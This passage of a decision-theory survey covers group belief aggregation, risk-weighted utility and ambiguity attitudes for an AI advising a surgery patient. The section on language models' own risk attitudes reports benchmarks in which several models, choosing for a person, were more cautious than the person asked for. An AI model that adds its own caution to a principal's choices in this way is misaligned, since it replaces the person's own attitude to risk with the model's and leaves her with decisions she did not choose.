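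*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) proves that, when there are more than two states, essentially the only way for a group to meet four requirements is to average its members' utilities linearly and their beliefs geometrically. The group must maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule on whatever everyone learns, and respond smoothly to changes in its members' preferences. When its members agree about every probability, it must also be indifferent between two options whenever they all are.

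Dietrich's unanimity requirement is weaker than Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's restricted condition because people can hold the same belief on the basis of conflicting ones. He imagines people who all believe that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy. Some think that government advisers said so and were telling the truth, while the others think that the advisers denied it and were mistaken. The restricted condition requires a rule to respect this agreement, but Dietrich's does not.

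One drawback of geometric averaging is that if any member with positive weight gives a state zero probability, the group must too. Another is that the average can depend on how finely the states are divided. If the hospital had combined infection and heart failure into one state called "failure", the geometric probability of success before the scan would have been 0.40 instead of 0.425. Linear averages don't have this problem, though Dietrich points out that people's own probabilities often change when someone splits a state.

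If a single expert gets full weight, both averages give that expert's own probabilities, so there is no need to choose between them. Dietrich conjectures that only this kind of rule can satisfy his requirements and the restricted Pareto condition together. He calls such a rule degenerate because one person dictates the group's beliefs. A designer who has chosen the expert for its knowledge may not mind, and under the conjecture she can still distribute the weights on utilities as she likes.

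However, Dietrich shows that everyone's beliefs need a positive weight if the group must also update when only one person learns something. A rule that uses only the AI's probabilities cannot reflect what the patient alone knows, such as her childhood reaction to an anaesthetic, unless she tells the AI.

### Using a range of probabilities

The remaining approach is to let the collective have several probabilities for the same event. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) builds on a model from Danan and colleagues (2016) in which each person has a set of probabilities they consider plausible. A person ranks one act at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in their set. Otherwise, they may have no preference.

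Danan and colleagues showed that when people's utilities are sufficiently different, the full Pareto principle in this model requires the collective's set of probabilities to lie inside the set of every person whose utilities have a positive weight. If only the patient's utilities count, the collective may use the AI's probability as long as she also considers it plausible. Suppose she puts the chance of success somewhere between 0.6 and 0.75. This range includes her threshold of 0.7, so she has no preference about the operation. If the AI's probability is 0.72, the collective can use it to choose surgery without overriding her. It could not do so with a probability of 0.9, which is outside her range.

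This role for an expert is modest but useful. It also suggests that hospitals should ask patients for a range, since a patient who is only unsure may appear to disagree with an AI if she has to give a single figure.

To allow the collective a wider choice of probabilities, Danan and colleagues weakened the unanimity principle so that it applies only when everyone values the relevant outcomes the same way. The collective's probabilities must then lie within the range that everyone's sets of probabilities span together. If the patient says exactly 0.6 and the AI exactly 0.9, the collective can use any figures from 0.6 to 0.9, including 0.9 alone.

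Kurata and Nakamura think this leaves too much freedom. Suppose a reform would give each of two politicians a utility of 30 in one state and −70 in the other, while the status quo gives them 0. The reform is worthwhile only if the first state has probability at least 0.7. One politician considers anything from 0.6 to 0.8 plausible, and the other anything from 0.2 to 0.3, so neither will say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Yet the collective could adopt 0.8 as its only probability and approve the reform.

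They propose that when the members have the same tastes, the collective should also share their unwillingness to endorse an act. For every way of picking one probability from each member's set, the collective's set must then include at least one weighted average of the picks. If the picks are 0.6 and 0.3, it must include some probability from 0.3 to 0.6. A designer can still rely on an expert, but she must adopt the expert's whole range. If the first politician were the expert, the collective could use 0.6 to 0.8, but not 0.8 alone.

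The restriction to shared tastes is necessary. Suppose the reform gives one politician 30 and the other −70, with the winner depending on the state, and both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good, because each can imagine being the likely winner. But the reform's average utility is −20 in both states. Their agreement is spurious even though their beliefs are identical, because each relies on a different part of the probability range.

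Using ranges can leave the decision open. If the collective considers every value from the patient's 0.6 to the AI's 0.9 plausible, it has no preference between operating and not operating. The hospital still has to do one or the other, so it needs a further rule for these cases, such as leaving the patient untreated unless she consents.

### What each rule gives up

| Rule | Does it permit the expert's beliefs with the principal's values? | What it gives up |
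|---|---|---|
| Respect agreement only after the uncertainty is resolved | Yes | Any say for unanimous preferences based on differing beliefs, and guidance on whose probabilities to use |
| Restricted Pareto condition, with linear averages | Yes, if the expert's belief counts | Agreement about acts whose chances anyone disputes, and consistent updating unless one person has full weight on beliefs |
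| No-betting condition | Not against a preference that some shared belief would justify | A complete ranking of acts |
| Everyone gains by everyone's beliefs | Yes, if the expert's belief counts | Agreement that any one person's forecast contradicts, and a complete ranking |
| Sum of each person's own expected utility | No | A single forecast of what will happen |
| Critch's shifting weights | No | Lasting protection for the interests of people who predict badly |
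| Linear utilities with geometric beliefs | Yes, if the expert learns what the principal knows | Some agreement about undisputed chances, and, unless one person has full weight on beliefs, stability when someone redescribes the states |
| Sets of beliefs, full Pareto principle | Only for probabilities that the principal also finds plausible | A decision in every case |
| Sets of beliefs, agreement only where tastes match | Yes, though Kurata and Nakamura would require the expert's whole range | Agreement between people with different tastes, and a decision in every case |

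## Carrying over the principal's attitude to risk

The rules for combining beliefs and values mostly assume that a person's probabilities and utilities determine her choice. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give a counterexample. Nate and Kate are choosing between an exciting restaurant that doesn't take reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both think they have about a 50 per cent chance of getting a table at the exciting one, and both would value dinner there more than twice as much as dinner at the mediocre one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre one.

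Suppose dinner at the exciting restaurant is worth 1 to each of them, dinner at the mediocre one 0.45, and no dinner 0. Under expected utility theory, both should take the chance, because its expected utility is 0.5 and the mediocre restaurant's is 0.45. Kate gives more weight to the possibility of going hungry, though she isn't wrong about the odds or the food. Her *risk attitude* is how much weight she gives to worse and better outcomes when she knows the probabilities, and an AI that chose for her would also need to know it.

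### Curved utility and pure caution

Expected utility theory allows the kind of caution that comes from valuing each extra pound less than the last. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) gives the example of someone who prefers £100 for certain to a 50 per cent chance of £300, although the gamble pays £150 on average. If her utility is the square root of the money she wins, the certain £100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of only 8.7. The combined decision already reflects this kind of caution because it uses the principal's utilities.

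Curvature in the utility function doesn't explain every cautious choice. In another of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three. If all lives are equally valuable, the third life saved is worth as much as the first, so the gamble saves 1.5 lives on average, compared with 1 for the safe option. Expected utility theory would require the gamble even if its chance of success were 34 per cent. Thoma expects that many people would still choose to save one person for certain, and considers this neither irrational nor immoral. She calls this caution about value itself "pure" risk aversion.

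In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described the best-known evidence for a separate attitude to risk. The choices he posed are easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

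Most people prefer A to B but D to C. If winning nothing has utility 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 · u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 · u($5 million), and preferring D to C means the opposite, so no utility function, however curved, can satisfy both. Savage's axioms rule out the pattern because A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D, so those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. But they do affect how safe each bet is as a whole, since A guarantees $1 million while C will probably pay nothing.

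### Buchak's formula

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, that permits these choices. It starts by listing an act's possible outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. The person is sure of getting at least the worst, so its utility counts in full. Each improvement on it then counts according to the probability of doing at least that well, after a function r has adjusted that probability:

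REU(a) = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 2 to n.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p², which gives improvements less weight and so describes a cautious person. Squaring gives an act the value she would expect from the worse of two independent tries at it.

Suppose $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2. With squared probabilities, A is worth 1 and B 0.9901, while C is worth 0.0121 and D 0.02. This person prefers A to B and D to C, as most people do.

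Suppose the AI gives the operation a 0.8 chance of success, and the patient completely trusts that figure. Recovery is still worth 1 to her, living untreated 0.7 and death 0. Operating has an expected utility of 0.8, so the combined decision is to operate. But if she squares probabilities, operating is worth only 0.8² = 0.64 to her, which is less than 0.7, so she refuses. She would consent only if the chance of success were at least about 0.84.

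This conflict differs from the earlier ones because the principal and the AI agree about every probability and she has supplied every utility. Unless she maximises expected utility herself, total trust doesn't guarantee that she will accept the combined decision.

The 0.7 has to measure how much she values living untreated, apart from any dislike of gambling. A standard gamble would have given 0.84 for her, which already reflects her caution, so squaring the AI's probability as well would count that caution twice.

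A cautious attitude doesn't always favour leaving her untreated. In the twelve-month version of her choice, surgery had a 0.5 chance of a result worth 1, a 0.4 chance of one worth 0.4, and a 0.1 chance of death. Its risk-weighted value is 0.9² × 0.4 + 0.5² × 0.6, or about 0.47. Her illness was as likely to decline as to stay stable, so living untreated was a gamble between 0.3 and 0.8. Its risk-weighted value is about 0.43, so surgery is still the better option. An AI that treated her caution simply as a reason against surgery would get this wrong.

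### Could a finer description of the outcomes replace the weighting?

Defenders of expected utility theory can reply that Kate and Nate don't value the outcomes equally. Going hungry after turning down a reservation may feel worse to Kate than it would to Nate, and an analyst could give that outcome its own, lower utility. The same reply works for Allais's choices. Winning nothing is more painful after choosing B than after choosing D, because choosing B meant giving up a certain million.

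The reply is convincing when people really have such a feeling, but the feeling can need to be implausibly strong. If $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, preferring A to B requires the disappointment on ticket 1 to be more than nine times as bad as winning $1 million is good.

It also disrupts the division of labour between the patient and the AI. To explain her refusal this way, the analyst would have to distinguish "death after taking an avoidable risk" from death in general and give it a negative utility. Exactly matching her squared probabilities requires a utility of −p, where p is the operation's chance of success, because

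p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−p) = p².

This death has a utility of −0.8 if the AI's forecast is 0.8, and −0.9 if the forecast is 0.9. The hospital could no longer ask for her utilities first and add the forecast later, because each new forecast would change them.

A separate weighting avoids this. The AI supplies p, the patient supplies u and r, and each can change without the others. Clatterbuck and colleagues also prefer to keep r separate because doing so explains more. They add Tate, who dislikes the food at the exciting restaurant but doesn't mind risk. He and Kate both choose the mediocre restaurant, but if the exciting one started taking reservations, only Kate would switch. An AI that had recorded only a single low utility for the exciting restaurant would lack the information needed to decide which of them to rebook.

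### The AI as a proxy or a tool

Even with r kept separate, someone must decide whose r to use. The AI's accuracy gives it no special authority to replace the patient's attitude to risk, because no record of past operations could show that she should care only about the average. This holds even though Buchak, as Clatterbuck and colleagues explain, treats a risk attitude as a strategy for getting what one values, which might seem to make it a choice for an expert.

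Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of what an AI agent is for. As a *proxy*, it represents its user and should take the risks she would take. As an *off-the-shelf tool*, it exists to get good results, and its developers set its risk attitude or offer a limited choice. Their example of the second model is a brokerage's menu of three portfolios, none of which is all stocks or all bonds. From 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1 per cent a year with a maximum loss of 14 per cent, and the aggressive one 10 per cent a year with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent.

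The choice between the models depends partly on whether people care about risk in itself. Suppose your adviser secretly stakes your retirement savings on a wild bet and wins. If you care only about the money, you have lost nothing. But if you also care about not having your savings gambled, you have still lost something you value, and only a proxy would have protected you.

Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards tools because some users would want reckless agents, developers would share the blame for the harm, and attitudes to risk are hard to measure accurately enough to copy. These are good reasons to limit the settings available for a car, which can kill other people, but they are weaker for an operation whose risks fall on the patient. One compromise they list is to follow the user's attitude within guardrails. A hospital could then follow any attitude in a reasonable range and refuse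 only the extremes.

### One choice or thousands

The same AI may make the same kind of decision for thousands of people, which creates what Thoma calls the *moral proxy problem*. The AI could be acting for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice, or for a designer or regulator who controls many such choices at once. Thoma argues that a cautious choice can be reasonable for the individual but not for the designer.

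If the rescue centre faces its choice 100 times, always taking the safe option saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car can either stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

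Thoma doesn't claim that the designer's view should always win. If it did, individuals would live with choices they would never have made, and companies or governments would control decisions that people used to make for themselves. But following individual attitudes leads to more deaths, which she thinks its defenders have overlooked.

Her argument applies less directly to surgery. Suppose 1,000 patients all share our patient's utilities and attitude, and the AI gives each a 0.8 chance of recovery. If the hospital operates on them all, about 800 will recover, so their utilities will almost certainly add up to more than the 700 they would total untreated. But about 200 patients who would otherwise have lived will die, and all of them would have refused the operation. No patient receives the average result, and each faces the same risk however many others take it. In the rescue case, the people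 in danger have not chosen either option, and more of them survive if the centre gambles.

The near-certainty of a better total also depends on the cases being independent, as Thoma assumes, but one AI's forecasts may all share the same error. If the true chance of success were 0.65, operating on everyone would produce a total of about 650, which is worse than leaving them untreated, and adding more patients wouldn't help.

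The argument is strongest when one person faces many similar gambles, as when an AI trades for an investor. Suppose she squares probabilities and can repeatedly choose between a sure gain of 0.7 and a 0.8 chance of 1. A single gamble is worth 0.64 to her, so she would decline it. But 100 independent gambles would pay 80 in total, give or take a few, and by the same formula the package is worth about 78 to her, compared with 70 for the sure gains. An AI that applied her attitude to each trade separately would make a choice she would reject, so it should apply r to the plan as a whole.

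### Measuring attitudes in people

The usual way to measure a person's attitude to risk is a price list. In a well-known version by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people make ten choices between a safe lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in both lotteries rises from 10 to 100 per cent down the list. Someone who cares only about the average payoff chooses the safe lottery four times and then switches. Between 56 and 81 per cent of people switched later, depending on the experimental condition.

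A person may switch late because their utility for money is curved or because they give extra weight to bad outcomes. To tell which, an analyst needs other evidence, such as the person's choices in Allais's pairs of gambles or, for health, a time trade-off.

Clatterbuck and colleagues find the broader evidence discouraging. People are more cautious when real money is at stake than when they imagine it, and more cautious when selling a lottery than when buying one. Changing the method of measuring caution can even change which of two people counts as more cautious. Choices also depend on how the options are described. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two responses to an epidemic in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent of people chose the one whose result was certain. When they described the same results as deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

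Researchers also disagree on the right formula. Squaring the probabilities can produce Allais's choices but not the common ratio effect, because dividing all the chances by four divides both values by sixteen and leaves their order unchanged. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, three-quarters of people departed from expected utility theory at least once in the questions designed to detect this. But a model that allowed for such departures predicted their later choices about as well as one that didn't.

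More direct questions seem to work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks in general, and the answers predicted their behaviour in experiments with real money. Attitudes to risk in health, money, driving and other areas were correlated at about 0.5, so a person's general attitude is informative but leaves much of the variation between areas unexplained. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into a few broad classes and adjusting within each domain.

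A rough measure of the patient's attitude to risk may be enough. If r(p) is p raised to some power, surgery with a success probability of 0.8 is better than living untreated for any power below about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, it is better for any power below about 3.4. The hospital only needs to know whether her power is above or below the threshold, and it can show her both options if she is close to it.

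### Language models have attitudes of their own

If a language model makes the final choice, its own caution may affect the result. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models choices between a sure number of tokens and an even gamble worth 10 tokens on average. The table shows the sure amount that five of the models treated as equal to the gamble. For a model that chooses only by the average, this amount would be about 9.5, because the sure amounts rise one token at a time.

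| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Five of the nine models reliably changed how cautious they were depending on the recipient, and all five were most cautious for a person. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 gave up about a fifth of the average payoff on behalf of someone whose attitude to risk they knew nothing about. If a hospital told such a model that a patient was cautious, the model might add her caution to its own.

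In OpenAI's full-size models, caution has largely disappeared over successive generations. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly just calculate a gamble's average payoff, which would also explain why their answers depend less on wording. Opus 5 is an exception on both counts. But even GPT-5.6 Sol became more cautious with larger sums. It was neutral about gambles worth $10 on average, but when the average was $10 million, it would accept a certain amount about 8 per cent lower instead. For Claude Sonnet 5, that discount rose from 10 to 24 per cent. A developer who tests an agent on small sums may therefore misjudge how it will handle large ones. The gambles were all hypothetical and had even odds, so they may not predict what a model would do about a 1 per cent risk of death.

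*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two older models with survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models chose more cautiously than the participants.

Telling a model what attitude to adopt has worked unevenly. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models that set minimum prices for auctions behaved almost the same when told to be risk-averse as when told nothing, though telling them to seek risk raised their prices. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reports that instructions had too strong an effect. Simulated people normally switched to a risky option when its reward reached about 125 tokens, but switched at only 20 when told to be risk-taking. Stronger or weaker wording didn't produce attitudes in between.

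Models can also apply an attitude to risk where it is irrelevant. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. In these auctions, it is best to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, however cautious you are. Models told that they would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10 bid 4.71 below the item's value on average, compared with 2.67 below without the instruction.

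*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) reports that a prompt asking for risk aversion also activates unrelated concepts, whereas directly adjusting the relevant internal features changes choices between shares and government bonds more gradually. For a combined decision, it is simpler to have the model supply the probabilities and ordinary software apply the patient's r in a formula, so that nobody has to rely on the model's interpretation of "cautious".

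### Separating caution from distrust

An AI that learned r from the patient's choices could still get r wrong. Suppose it sees her refuse operations whenever it reports a 0.8 chance of success. She may believe the 0.8 and square it because she is cautious about risk. Or she may think the AI is overconfident, put the chance at 0.64, and maximise expected utility. Either way she values the operation at 0.64 and refuses, but the hospital should treat the two cases differently. In the first case, the combined decision ought to respect her caution. In the second, she has no unusual attitude to risk, and an AI that recorded one would again be misreading her belief about the probability.

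Clatterbuck and colleagues note that risk weighting can be hard to distinguish from mistakes about probability, even in ordinary experiments. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates two similar factors in AI systems by estimating how strongly a model responds to the risk it perceives, and then how far its decisions still lean towards caution or daring. A hospital would need to separate these factors in a similar way for a person.

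One way is to compare the AI's forecasts with odds that nobody disputes. The hospital could choose a past patient whose result it has on file and ask the AI how likely that patient was to go home within a week. If the AI answers 0.8, our patient can say how much she would pay for a bet that wins £10 if the past patient went home within a week, and for another that wins £10 if not. She then says how much she would pay for a chance to win £10 by drawing a winning ball from a bag of 100. The curvature of her utility should hardly matter for sums this small.

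| | Bag with 80 winning balls | Bet that it happened | Bag with 20 winning balls | Bet that it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.8 and squares it | £6.40 | £6.40 | £0.40 | £0.40 |
| Believes 0.64, no weighting | £8.00 | £6.40 | £2.00 | £3.60 |
| Believes 0.7 and squares it | £6.40 | £4.90 | £0.40 | £0.90 |

The first two women would pay the same for the bet that it happened, but their prices for the bags distinguish them. These prices also separate caution from distrust when a woman has both, as in the third row. Her £6.40 for the first bag shows that she squares probabilities, so her £4.90 for the forecast implies that she believes the probability is 0.7. The hospital should apply the weighting it learns from each woman's bag prices to the AI's own probability of 0.8. It would then leave the first and third women untreated. For the second, the combined decision would be to operate,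 and her refusal would reflect an ordinary disagreement about the facts.

She may also pay less for both bets on the forecast than for the matching bags, perhaps because she dislikes betting on probabilities she can't verify. Distrust of the 0.8 can't explain both lower prices, because if she thinks the event is less likely than the AI's forecast, she must think its failure is more likely.

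## Carrying over the principal's attitude to unknown probabilities

Suppose an AI forecasts the probability of an event, and a bag contains a known mix of balls that gives the same odds. A patient who would pay less to bet on the event, and also less to bet against it, than to make the matching bets on a draw from the bag may dislike *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. That dislike can lead her to reject a decision that combines the AI's probabilities with her utilities, even if she has no better estimate than the AI's.

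### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and every winning bet pays the same prize.

| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
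| 4 | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, but the second implies the reverse, since yellow wins in both of those bets. An attitude to known risks doesn't explain the choices either. The prizes are identical, so even a very cautious person would choose whichever bet she thought more likely to win.

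Like Allais's choices between lotteries, these choices violate Savage's axioms. Ellsberg nevertheless considered the behaviour deliberate and orderly. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, accept that its rationality is debatable but think many people would stand by it after reflection.

Aversion to unknown probabilities may also be weaker than the example suggests. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the point at which people considered known and unknown odds equally attractive, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. A hospital should therefore measure a patient's attitude to ambiguity instead of assuming that she is strongly averse to it.

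### Deciding by the worst case

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the best-known rule that permits Ellsberg's choices. The person has a set C of probability distributions, and she values each act at the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it:

V(a) = min Σ p(s) · u(a(s)), taken over all p in C.

If winning is worth 1, then under this rule a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 and a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3, so the rule matches the common choices.

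The rule follows from a weaker version of an axiom of expected utility theory. The original axiom requires that if someone prefers one act to another, mixing both with any third act in the same proportions does not change her preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same result in every state. They also require that if she finds two acts equally good, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. The urn shows why she might like the mixture more. A bet on either black or yellow might have no chance of winning, but tossing a coin to choose between the two bets gives exactly a one-third chance whatever the urn holds.

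Suppose the AI reports that the patient's operation has a chance of success between 0.65 and 0.95. Under the worst-case rule, the operation is worth 0.65 to her. Living untreated is worth 0.7, so she refuses the operation. If the AI had given only the midpoint, 0.8, the combined decision would have been to operate.

The rule can favour acting, because inaction has a worst case too. In an earlier version of her choice, life with a stable illness was worth 0.8 and life with a severe decline 0.3. If the chance of stability is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, living untreated is worth only 0.45 at worst, so she has the operation.

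A less extreme rule puts a weight *a* on the worst case and 1 − *a* on the best. With living untreated back at 0.7, she has the operation if

0.65a + 0.95(1 − a) ≥ 0.7,

which holds when *a* is at most about 0.83. Under the same rule, anyone with *a* above 0.5 makes Ellsberg's choices. A patient can therefore dislike ambiguity enough to prefer the red bet and still accept the operation.

### Who should supply the range?

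Under the worst-case rule, a wide set of probabilities can reflect either poor evidence or a person's caution. This makes it hard to have the AI supply the set and the patient supply only her utilities.

Two patients, Joan and Mary, are each deciding whether to have an operation. Joan thinks the evidence allows any chance of success from 0.65 to 0.95, and she decides by the worst case. Mary thinks it allows anything from 0.6 to 1, but she is less cautious and moves each end a quarter of the way towards the middle before taking the worst case. That also gives her a range of 0.65 to 0.95, so they make the same choices about the operation. Then new evidence narrows the range to 0.68 to 0.92 for both of them. Joan now values the operation at 0.68 and refuses, while Mary values it at 0.71 and accepts.

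Klibanoff and colleagues object that the worst-case model mixes beliefs with attitudes in this way. In *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) add that nothing in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory justifies reading the set as the person's information, because the model doesn't include that information.

Letting the AI supply the set of probabilities doesn't automatically solve this problem. The AI might be 50 per cent confident that the true success rate is between 0.74 and 0.86, and 90 per cent confident that it is between 0.65 and 0.95. Both statements are accurate, but a patient who decides by the worst case would accept the operation if given the narrow range and refuse it if given the wide one. If the AI's developers choose the confidence level, they partly determine how cautious her decision is.

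### Separating evidence from caution

In *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) try to separate the ambiguity a person perceives from her attitude to it, using only her choices. They call a preference between two acts unambiguous if it still holds when both are mixed with any third act. These preferences correspond to a set of probabilities, and one act is unambiguously preferred to another when it is at least as good under every probability in the set. They interpret the set as the ambiguity she perceives, and represent her attitude separately. The weighted worst-and-best rule is a special case.

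In a combined decision, the expert would supply the set of probabilities and the principal would supply the attitude. But when someone's choices follow the worst-case rule, the method gives the same set as Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, so it can still misrepresent people like Mary. It would describe her as perceiving a range of 0.65 to 0.95 and being as cautious as possible, although she actually thinks the range is wider and is less cautious than Joan.

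Klibanoff and colleagues instead assign a probability to each distribution that might be correct. Their formula is

V(a) = Σ μ(π) · φ(EU_π(a)), summed over the distributions π.

Here μ(π) is the probability the person gives to π being the right distribution, and EU_π(a) is the act's expected utility under π. The function φ describes her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is linear, only the average of these expected utilities matters, and she maximises ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, she dislikes having her expected utility depend on which distribution is right.

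Suppose the AI thinks the operation's true success rate is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.95. One form that Klibanoff and colleagues derive is φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity. The table gives the known chance of success that the patient would find as good as this uncertain one.

| α | Equivalent known chance | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.80 | Operate |
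| 5 | 0.75 | Operate |
| 10 | 0.71 | Operate |
| 20 | 0.68 | Refuse |
| Unlimited | 0.65 | Refuse |

The patient refuses if α is above about 13.5, and the worst-case rule is the limit as α increases. If new evidence makes 0.95 three times as likely as 0.65, a patient with an α of 20 values the operation at 0.72 and accepts. A worst-case patient still refuses, because 0.65 remains possible. In this model, the expert supplies the possible success rates and their probabilities, and the principal supplies her utilities and φ.

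This separation has critics too. To identify φ from choices, an analyst has to observe bets on which distribution is right, but a single operation can never settle such a bet. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) give the model a foundation that covers the case where the person believes data could reveal the true distribution. That case would suit a common operation, whose success rate becomes clear after thousands of patients, better than an experimental one.

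Larry Epstein challenged the smooth ambiguity model in 2010 with thought experiments in Ellsberg's style. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that the model handles them naturally and still separates ambiguity from attitudes to it. Gajdos and colleagues object more narrowly that the separation holds only if the beliefs inferred from a person's choices match the information she has. Nehring (2016) is more sceptical of the whole approach, on the grounds that no formal argument can infer a person's thoughts from behaviour alone.

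These objections are strongest when an analyst tries to infer both parts from one person's choices. A combined decision needs less, because the AI can state its evidence openly. Gajdos and colleagues offer a model that suits this well. It takes a set of probabilities as given information and then asks how the person responds to it. In one version, she puts a weight ε on the worst case and 1 − ε on a central estimate, which for a simple range is the midpoint. For the operation, this gives

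0.65ε + 0.8(1 − ε),

so she consents if ε is at most two-thirds.

A hospital could measure ε with a bag of 100 balls, of which somewhere between 20 and 80 are winners. If the patient is indifferent between this bag and one with exactly 38 winners, her ε is 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38. Both bags offer the same prize, so the curvature of her utility and her weighting of known risks don't affect the match. With this ε, she would value the operation the same as one with a known 0.74 chance of success. She would accept it, unless her attitude to known risks also made her cautious.

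| Rule | From the expert | From the principal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Set of probabilities | Utilities | The set may already include caution |
| Weighted worst and best | Set of probabilities | Utilities and *a* | A set inferred from choices may not match the evidence |
| Worst case and central estimate | Set of probabilities | Utilities and ε | Someone must decide where the set ends |
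| Smooth model | Possible distributions and how likely each is | Utilities and φ | The expert must be able to say how likely each distribution is |

An attitude measured with bags may still not apply to surgery. Gajdos and colleagues suggest that investors may favour shares in their own country because information about them is easier to get. A patient might similarly mind a bag with unknown contents much less than an unfamiliar operation, so the hospital should also ask the patient about hypothetical treatments with a stated range of success rates.

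### Doubting the experts

Ambiguity can come from the experts as well as from the evidence. Suppose the AI puts the chance of success at 0.9, the surgeon puts it at 0.6, and the patient doesn't know how much to trust each. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, studies a rule in which the decision maker has a set of possible weights for the experts and judges each act by the weights that make it look worst. If the patient thinks the AI deserves a weight between 0.25 and 0.75, the chance of success ranges from 0.675 to 0.825. She judges the surgery by the lowest figure, 0.675, and refuses. With equal weights the chance would be 0.75, and she would accept.

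The principal's attitude may also depend on which experts disagree. In one of Yang's examples, a decision maker is cautious when the experts she trusts most disagree, but hopeful when less trusted ones do. She reasons that the less trusted experts have little influence on her estimate, so believing the more optimistic one can't make it far wrong. A single number for her aversion to ambiguity would therefore describe her attitude poorly.

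Old forecasts can help show how much to trust an expert. Yang imagines that Alice gives a 0.9 chance of no disease outbreak and a 0.1 chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain that it is mild, and Bob is still certain that it is severe. Someone who heard only their new opinions might consider the two equally likely. But averaging their original opinions and then updating gives "severe" a probability of about 0.91, because Alice had thought any outbreak unlikely. Yang uses this example to question the requirement, which Dietrich adopts, that averaging opinions before updating on new evidence must give the same result as averaging them afterwards. The example also gives a hospital a reason to keep every forecast instead of only the latest.

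A decision maker can also be right to be more pessimistic than every expert she consults. In another of Yang's examples, she is considering buying an antique that would gain her 100 if it is good and lose her 200 if it is bad. It could be good in two ways, G₁ or G₂. If all the experts are certain of G₁, she buys it. If some are certain of G₁ and others of G₂, they all still expect her to gain 100, but their disagreement makes her doubt that any of them knows what it is. She should decline if she now thinks it has more than a one-third chance of being bad.

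The same can happen in medicine, even without any dislike of ambiguity. Suppose two AIs classify a patient's tumour, which is one of three types. Before either AI examines it, the types have these probabilities.

| Tumour | Initial chance | What each AI reports | Chance that surgery works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.4 | A in 95% of cases, otherwise B | 0.9 |
| Type B | 0.4 | B in 95% of cases, otherwise A | 0.9 |
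| Type C | 0.2 | A or B at random | 0 |

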